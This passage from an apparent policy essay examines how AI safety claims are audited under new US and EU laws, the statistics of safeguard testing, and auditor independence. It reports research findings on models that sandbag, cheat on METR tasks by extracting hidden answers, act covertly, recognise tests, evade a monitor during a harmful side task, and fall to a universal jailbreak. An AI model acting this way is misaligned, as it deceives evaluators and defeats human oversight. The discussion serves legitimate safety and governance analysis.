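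The legislature did not keep this protection. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), having had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. This is a sensible compromise, but the text refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could therefore tell a jury that it had submitted to an audit, and the victim's lawyers would have to show that the auditor found problems or hardly looked for them. Power would expect the developer's statement to reassure the jury in either case.

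### Auditors as interpreters of the law

Legislators who require an audit usually leave a lot for auditors to decide. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examined two laws on online platforms, Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. They also looked at what companies told officials during consultations and the services audit firms advertised.

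The European law requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risk", which includes effects on fundamental rights and democratic processes. It does not prescribe a method, so someone has to decide what counts as an adequate assessment of a platform's effect on democracy. Terzis and colleagues argue that once the law recognises certain people as legitimate auditors, much of this decision passes from politicians and researchers to those auditors. They expect traditional audit firms to be influential, and warn that the firms' standard procedures could displace researchers' more ambitious methods, or that subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken those methods.

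An audit firm with many clients has commercial reasons to want a procedure that junior staff can repeat. If its competitors adopt something similar and regulators accept the reports, developers will reasonably treat the procedure as a legal requirement, though no legislator voted for it. The demand for precise rules in American nursing homes at least went through legislators and officials, whom voters could blame. Terzis and colleagues based their prediction on laws that had produced few audits by then, so their argument is best treated as a warning.

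New American laws leave auditors similar freedom. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of large AI developers, and auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Hardly any such standards exist for frontier AI. The auditor must have experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify with few experts of its own.

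Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, expects few candidates to qualify at first. Traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developer. An accounting firm could sign the report and subcontract the testing to a safety laboratory. This could combine the strengths of both, provided that the accountants don't remove or soften the laboratory's unfavorable findings.

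California gives accountants a more explicit advantage in AB 1405, a law on registering AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules and address the required subject automatically meet the law's requirements on independence and report contents. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to California's accountancy board. There is a reasonable case for this, because accountants already have detailed rules and a body that can discipline them, while most AI evaluators have neither. But the accountants' professional association could then influence how much evidence an AI safety claim needs, even though it didn't design its rules for that purpose.

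### What the laws provide

The rules adopted by late 2026 differ widely in how much they demand. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most capable ones. Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, developers can show compliance partly by having independent outsiders evaluate the most capable models. New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Britain's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance is a government plan to develop the assurance industry, with an £11 million innovation fund. Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge, in September 2026.

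| Rule | Who chooses the assurer | Who sees the report | What an adverse finding triggers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, though the European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Nothing automatic, but the Commission can demand changes, impose fines or order a model's withdrawal | Duties from August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |
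| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No rule on individual reports; verifiers tell the state about their methods | Nothing under this law, though the audit can be evidence in a lawsuit | In force January 2027; criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit, from a register | The audited company | Recommendations to the company; the law's penalties are for auditors | January 2029 |
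| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state and the public, after the developer's redactions | Nothing automatic, but the Attorney General can sue over many of the faults an audit might find | January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer; the law requires no audit | The public learns how far outside evaluators took part | Nothing specific; the Attorney General can sue over breaches of the law | January 2027 |
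| UK assurance roadmap | The developer, if it wants assurance | No rule | Nothing | Published September 2025 |
| White House Accord | The company | The pledge to use "an independent external auditor or evaluator" names no recipient | No legal penalty | Signed September 2026 |

None of these rules makes an adverse finding stop a release automatically. The European Commission comes closest to the kind of public authority that critics of private assurance want, because it can itself examine a model and order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that follows the code can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched and cannot find anyone qualified. As long as qualified evaluators are scarce,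 the second exception could excuse many developers. Terzis and colleagues note that, for some uses of AI, other parts of the AI Act require an authorised outside body to audit the developer's documentation of its compliance, which is much closer to a ritual check than testing a model is.

The American dates support the complaint that legislation is slow. Illinois's audit requirement starts about 18 months after the governor's signature in July 2026, and California's ban on unregistered auditors begins more than two years after the governor signed it. Both delays are longer than the period covered by Manheim and colleagues' history of ChatGPT. Some delay is hard to avoid, because requiring developers to hire qualified auditors immediately would have led to many audits by unqualified ones.

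#### Illinois

SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins, although New York City already requires audits of some hiring software. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that its model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. For example, the model might give expert-level help with a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An auditor must examine every year whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains this requirement.

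The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the plan. This writes control of control into law, but it could still be informative, because a developer whose head of safety can't delay a launch has a problem that no test of its model would reveal.

One provision in the same section of the law could lead an auditor to examine the systems themselves, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor could decide that checking compliance requires a substantive test of that figure, and send such requests to the developer's model. But the law also excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor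 could therefore do a largely documentary check, reading only the developer's own test report and deciding that the developer had reasonable grounds for the claim. Audit firms will probably decide which approach becomes normal, unless the Attorney General or a court tells them which to use.

The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be justified for the details of a dangerous capability, but they would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding a year later, or for anyone else to repeat the work.

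Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The developer can still redact the report if officials ask for access to it. The law provides for confidential treatment of any full copy the state may hold, but gives officials no express right to demand one. Officials may therefore have trouble telling whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

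An adverse report carries no penalty in itself. The Attorney General can sue a developer for making prohibited statements, not following its own plan or not hiring an auditor, and a report describing these breaches would supply much of the evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Bad publicity and the risk of further penalties are probably stronger deterrents.

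Penalising a company for breaking its own plan also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a block rate of 99% and achieves 97% gives the Attorney General something to use in court, which it could have avoided by committing only to "robust, industry-leading safeguards". The law requires the plan to describe how the company sets thresholds and reduces risks, but it doesn't fix an acceptable level of either. So an auditor could accurately confirm that a company had kept undemanding promises.

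Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and described it as one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws. The endorsement is weak evidence of capture, because a company that already pays for outside assessments has a legitimate reason to want its competitors to do so too.

#### California

The enacted version of SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply to be designated as IVOs, what qualifications they need, and how it will suspend or remove them.

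The agency's procedures must cover dishonest reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failures to follow appropriate standards and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence. They don't have to cover how safe the verifier's clients turned out to be. Officials could treat a missed disaster as a sign of incompetence, but the state has kept the licensing and largely dropped the idea of judging verifiers by outcomes, which was central to Hadfield and Clark's plan.

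An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included both a state commission on AI safety standards and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final law, the agency instead convenes working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best and may catch one another arguing for standards that favor their own employers, but they share an interest in tests that all their employers can pass.

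Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its governance, funding and conflicts of interest. It does not have to report how many clients it examined or adverse conclusions it reached. Legislators could easily have required those two numbers. Publishing them would have helped the public spot a verifier that passes everyone, and would not have revealed any developer's secrets.

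AB 1405 regulates auditors more firmly. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The law covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. This definition closely matches control of control. It would exclude a technical test of a model unless the test were part of an audit of such controls.

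Some of its requirements address weaknesses in assurance. The auditor must list the matters it didn't assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access, and must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years. It may not audit its own work. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the auditor's employees have legal protection if they do the same. This applies Power's argument for whistleblowing to auditors.

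However, the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Officials will therefore know who conducts audits but will not routinely see the findings. If they decide an auditor has broken the rules, they must give it a chance to correct the problem before they remove it from the register. They can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

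The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, even though that version, too, mainly set up a system for enrolling auditors and receiving complaints. A public body that repeated audits or tested frontier models itself would need a much larger budget.

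#### New York and the federal proposals

New York almost required audits before Illinois did. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have made large developers hire third-party auditors and submit annual reports to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped the audit requirement from the final version. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require third-party audits either, even though the state's own expert group had recommended them.

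Large developers in New York must instead summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Government Technology reports that this office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. The office could be a stronger check than an audit requirement if it hires people who can test models, but if it only reads what developers send, its annual report will depend on their own claims.

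Under a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large developers would have to hire them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026). A new Virginia law instructs officials to study whether a similar system would be feasible there. A federal licensing law could replace the Illinois audits, because SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal rule instead if Illinois officials decide that the rule's audits and other requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.

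## Whether the evidence can test the claim

A legal requirement to audit a safety claim doesn't ensure that a test for the claim exists. If none does, the assurer has to examine something else, such as the developer's policy on the subject, and readers may mistake the result for an assessment of the claim itself. Assurance can become a ritual in this way even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

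People who disagree about assurance therefore disagree partly about how many safety claims anyone can test. Developers make at least five kinds, which become harder to test in roughly this order:

| Claim | Most direct test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A control exists (an unanswered alarm pauses the training run) | Set off an alarm and leave it unanswered | Whether real trouble would set off the alarm |
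| A safeguard works at a stated rate | Send a large random sample of requests | What happens when people adapt |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Try hard to draw it out | Whether a better attempt would succeed |
| The model has no hidden aims | Watch it in tempting situations | Whether it knew it was in a test |
| Future versions will stay safe | None until they exist | Whether the developer will test them |

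An assurer who can't test a claim near the bottom will be tempted to check one near the top instead.

### What 300 clean trials can support

The 99% block rate is one of the easier claims to test. Supporting it at 95% confidence takes 299 requests, all of them blocked. That number comes from a formula manufacturers use to decide how many items to test. Quality Digest writes it as *n* = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R is the claimed success rate. Here, *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

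In 1983 the statistician Hanley published a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. An operation that has harmed none of 30 patients could still harm one in ten.

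Stricter claims need much larger samples. A 99.9% claim needs 2,995 trials without a failure, according to a worked example in the documentation for "reliability", a software package for engineers. A 99.99% claim needs almost 30,000. A computer can send that many requests in a day, but someone also has to judge the answers.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. Safeguards that let through only 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still fail a 299-request test about a quarter of the time. If the test used 1,000 requests and allowed up to four failures, the same safeguards would pass more than 99% of the time, and a developer whose claim was false would be no more likely to pass than before.

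### People who keep trying

The rule of three applies only to independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. An assurer can accidentally break the independence condition by testing 300 rewordings of ten basic requests. Those tests may be closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

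Attackers who reword refused requests violate the second condition, because their chances improve as they learn. The wording that finally works might be so rare in the original pool that a random sample would almost never include it. Even an attacker who learns nothing has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 299 independent attempts against a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts, by the same arithmetic that makes 299 clean trials convincing.

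An assurer could instead count each attacker as one trial, so that the result would at least describe the people who cause concern. Suppose ten skilled teams each spend a week attacking the safeguards and none succeeds. The assurer can then be 95% confident that another such team would have at most about a 26% chance of succeeding. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 teams, all unsuccessful, which would be very expensive. The result would still not cover government hackers who could spend a year on the attack.

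OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, resists attempts to defeat its safeguards significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim partly on attacks by people inside and outside the company. An assurer could test the comparison by having the same teams attack both systems.

### Showing that a capability is absent

A single success can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid detection. According to the model's system card, the developer's public report on its tests, Anthropic had so clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability that it had little confidence in the results, and it had no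 other test ready.

A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research found evidence in 2025 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strategically underperforming, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments.

Even when a model does its best, the result can depend on how the test is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

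| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Each scoring rule has some merit. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what a model could do by breaking rules might reasonably count some cheating as ability. But a developer could claim that its model's time horizon was under two days, and whether the claim was true would depend on a scoring rule that most readers would never think to ask about.

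METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its tests were already running out of difficult tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but METR based it mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than on its own measurement.

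### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert misbehaviour by AI models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and the researchers edited that reasoning. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports that removing the remarks about testing raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

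Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is good evidence that o3's apparent belief about being tested affected its behaviour. In the first comparison, the unedited test understated the rate by nearly half. But the situations were artificial, so neither figure measures how often o3 misbehaves in ordinary use.

Assurers can't measure how well a model recognizes tests just by counting how often it mentions them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research, according to the model's system card. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. The mention counts alone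 would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested. Anthropic later examined the internal workings of another model, Mythos Preview, and by Apollo's account found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in only 0.8%.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use across 746 transcripts. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest model did best. The researchers regard these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt, if it answers honestly, which they could not check.

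The share of samples in which models mention tests has not risen steadily. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. In another article, Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures may not be strictly comparable.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. An assurer therefore has to find out how much recognising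 a test changes the behaviour of the model being assessed, and can't rely on the figures for o3.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them and would probably have noticed worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. On this reasoning, a cleaner record could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour, and METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which.

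### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural assurance, which relies on what a model does when people test it, can't show whether the model has a hidden aim. A model that hides an aim during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability.

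They call a claim's assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what somebody observed to what the developer claims. The claim may still be true.

Seth and Sankarapu measure an "audit gap" on a five-step scale of access, which runs from querying a model, through reading documents and seeing some or all of its internals, to inspection under state authority. There is a gap when the evidence a law accepts implicitly requires a higher level of access than outside evaluators routinely get. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and other frameworks, and found none for which evaluators had enough access to verify every kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questions, came closest because it mostly covers things that outsiders can measure, such as performance on specified inputs.

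Seth and Sankarapu's grading doesn't quite follow their definition. California's SB 53 accepts reports that developers write from their own tests and documents, which assumes little outside access. They give the law their worst grade anyway, because they think the safety properties behind those reports need evidence from inside the model. The gap that concerns them is between the claim and the evidence. They also read some of the claims into the laws. They say SB 53 explicitly requires risk reports and notice of serious incidents, but they think the absence of hidden aims is an implicit assumption. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts.

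They acknowledge that legislators may have chosen to regulate procedures because nobody could verify the results. This is a reasonable defence of the legislators, but it also describes how an assurer ends up checking a procedure while the public believes someone has checked the model.

The "cannot" in their title is also a little strong for current models. Apollo and OpenAI caught o3 acting covertly in tests even though it sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Behavioural tests can therefore detect a model that hides its aims badly, but they are least useful against one that hides them well, which would presumably be more dangerous.

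### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the access that some developers already give evaluators voluntarily:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes while it works.
- Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input, to see whether they affect the model's behaviour.
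- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training.

In their pilot, the assurer would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment to keep the model's weights secret. An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, and the assurer would publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the developer's results.

Some evidence suggests that studying a model's internals helps detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams with tools for this did much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team denied access to the data. In another study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with probes this accurate, rare deception would be hard to find. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would flag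 roughly 100 honest answers for each deceptive one.

Internal evidence can become a ritual too. A developer could train a model to give the expected probe readings without making it safer, and an assurer could report that "the probe reproduced" as if that proved the safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu raise this objection themselves and answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that governments should ask developers for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

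The pilot is also less ambitious than the argument for it. Its main example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which an assurer can already test fairly well by asking the model for such help. The technology limits the pilot further, because secure environments can handle models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but full analysis of models above 405 billion is not yet possible. For now, internal evidence would be easiest to get for smaller models, which matter less.

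### Changing the claim

A developer can sometimes replace an untestable claim with a related one that an assurer can test. For example, it could claim that its monitors would usually catch a model that acted on hidden aims, instead of claiming that the model has none. Anthropic tested something close to this by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. In the main version of the test, the model succeeded 18% of the time. The result is limited because it covers only the tasks and the monitor that Anthropic chose.

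Seth and Sankarapu object that this answers a different question from whether the model itself is safe, and the answer holds only while the monitoring works. OpenAI reports lower monitorability (roughly, how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour) for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm may learn more from a tested claim about monitors than from an untested one about the model's aims, as long as the developer states which claim it is making.

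Claims about how future versions will perform also need to be replaced with promises about what the developer will do. Even small changes around a model can have unpredictable effects. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a case in which the same supporting software raised one model to the top score on a measure and made no difference to another. A developer therefore can't honestly claim to know that next year's system will block 99% of prohibited requests, but it can promise to retest after every important change and withdraw the claim if the system fails. An assurer can check later whether it kept that promise.

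### When an assurer declines to conclude

Assurers can also say they don't know. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's aims without much more work and time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended). Anthropic included this in the model's system card, dated 5 February.

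Apollo declined to write "We found no instances of egregious misalignment", though the sentence would have been true and reassuring. Writing it would have been ritual compliance, and declining showed readers how little a clean result was worth. The AI Security Institute reported a clean result on the same model, but warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Both were honest, but a company or journalist can more easily quote the institute's finding without the warning.

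An assurer can also reach a conclusion while saying which parts of the argument are weak. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also called several supporting claims weak and suspected that similar misbehaviours remained undetected.

These examples count against the view that assurers always end up providing comfort. But Apollo's refusal did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model, and a developer that can publish "no assessment" and release anyway has little reason to give the next assurer more time. Warnings can also become routine, since readers will learn to skip the paragraph about models recognising tests if every report has the same one.

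Apollo at least varies its conclusions. In July 2026, it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models used for comparison. This is easier to support than a claim that the model has no hidden aims, but it would offer little reassurance if the older models also had hidden aims.

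## Whether assurers can be independent of those they examine

In most assurance markets, the examined company chooses the assurer, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A developer that dislikes an assurer's conclusions can therefore usually hire another one next time. Some critics think this arrangement explains most ritual compliance. If they are right, many assurers could already find more faults than they report, and changing who hires them would help more than better tests.

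Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of prohibited requests but privately knows that the rate is 97%. It can ask several assurers how they would test the claim, hire the one with the easiest test, and give that assurer only three weeks and no logs. If the result is still bad, it can ask for time to fix the fault before the result is published, and keep selling the system in the meantime. It can hire a different assurer the next year, but it may never need to, because an assurer that has seen a competitor lose a contract has a reason to be lenient.

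A developer can benefit from shopping for an assurer even if every assurer is honest. If each assurer has a 20% chance of passing a false claim by mistake, a developer that quietly tries three has about a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), and readers will see only the report it publishes.

Some delay before publishing an assessor's findings is reasonable. If a finding is a working method of defeating the safeguards, early publication would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. But unless the assessor and the developer agree on a deadline, the developer controls when the public learns of the fault.

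### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many of them have had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm they hire and pay. A plant that doesn't submit one can lose its water and electricity. The rules for auditors also looked strict. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

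A plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the results unreliable, and that the regulator's review was mostly a formality. This was almost purely ritual compliance, but it doesn't quite fit Power's theory because nobody involved seems to have taken comfort from the audits.

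The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants under the old system as a control group and chose 233 at random for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Control plants paid an average of about 24,000.
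- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of control plants, without telling the auditors beforehand. They found 56% of pollutant readings within the legal limit. The auditors had reported nearly 85%, which means they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. At the treatment plants, the gap was only about 5 percentage points.

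| Result | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors at control plants had favoured readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention. The new system reduced this practice but did not end it, as the remaining difference between 39% and 14% shows.

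Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the treatment group than at one in the control group. This gap is hard to explain by differences in skill or character, and is strong evidence that the firms already knew how to do better work.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants than at the control plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction came from a few very dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

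The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. They had a reason to, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits mainly where an adverse finding was likely to hurt them.

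#### What the experiment can say about AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or the central pool would achieve alone. They think the parts depend on one another, because a central pool without random assignment would still let plants choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated their measurements. Only the accuracy bonus started separately. When it did, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests the bonus worked, but something else could have changed at the same time.

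The greatest obstacle to copying the system for AI is that some safety claims are harder to check again than pollution readings. A second team can return to the same chimney two weeks later with the same kind of instrument, and comparing the results will usually reveal an invented reading. A block rate can be checked in nearly the same way, because a second assurer can send new requests to a stored copy of the AI system. But a second assurer checking a claim that a model has no hidden aims would have no better instrument than the first, so if they disagreed, nobody would know which of them deserved the bonus.

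Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of small and medium-sized plants, whereas frontier AI has only a few developers and not many more qualified assurers. The plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Even in Gujarat, the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people repeating the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

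### Factory inspections and credit ratings

Observational studies of other industries suggest the same. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and their colleagues analysed thousands of inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer of its goods, paid for the inspection. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had inspected the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

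These inspectors were not assigned at random, and factories that pay for their own inspections may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. A factory may also have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed them after the first. Still, the results for training and experience suggest that financial ties are not the only problem, since an inspector without them can miss a blocked fire exit through ignorance.

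The credit rating agencies that misjudged packages of loans before 2008 had plenty of expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams within one agency. The internal surveillance team judged these packages more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. So the agency apparently could have rated the packages more accurately than it did.

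Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. A difference between the ratings doesn't show which agency was right, but the difference was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. One would expect this if the wish to keep clients had influenced that agency's judgment.

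### Money, access and confidentiality in AI

AI developers don't always pay the people who examine them. The evaluators are mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and some are willing to use their own money. But a nonprofit that takes no fee still needs the developer to give it access. The developer can punish it for an unwelcome report by offering less time or fewer records the following year, and can describe this as a security measure.

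Government testers face the same problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards on a wide range of requests, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, but the institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards. Taxpayers fund the institute, so a conflict of interest over fees cannot explain this.

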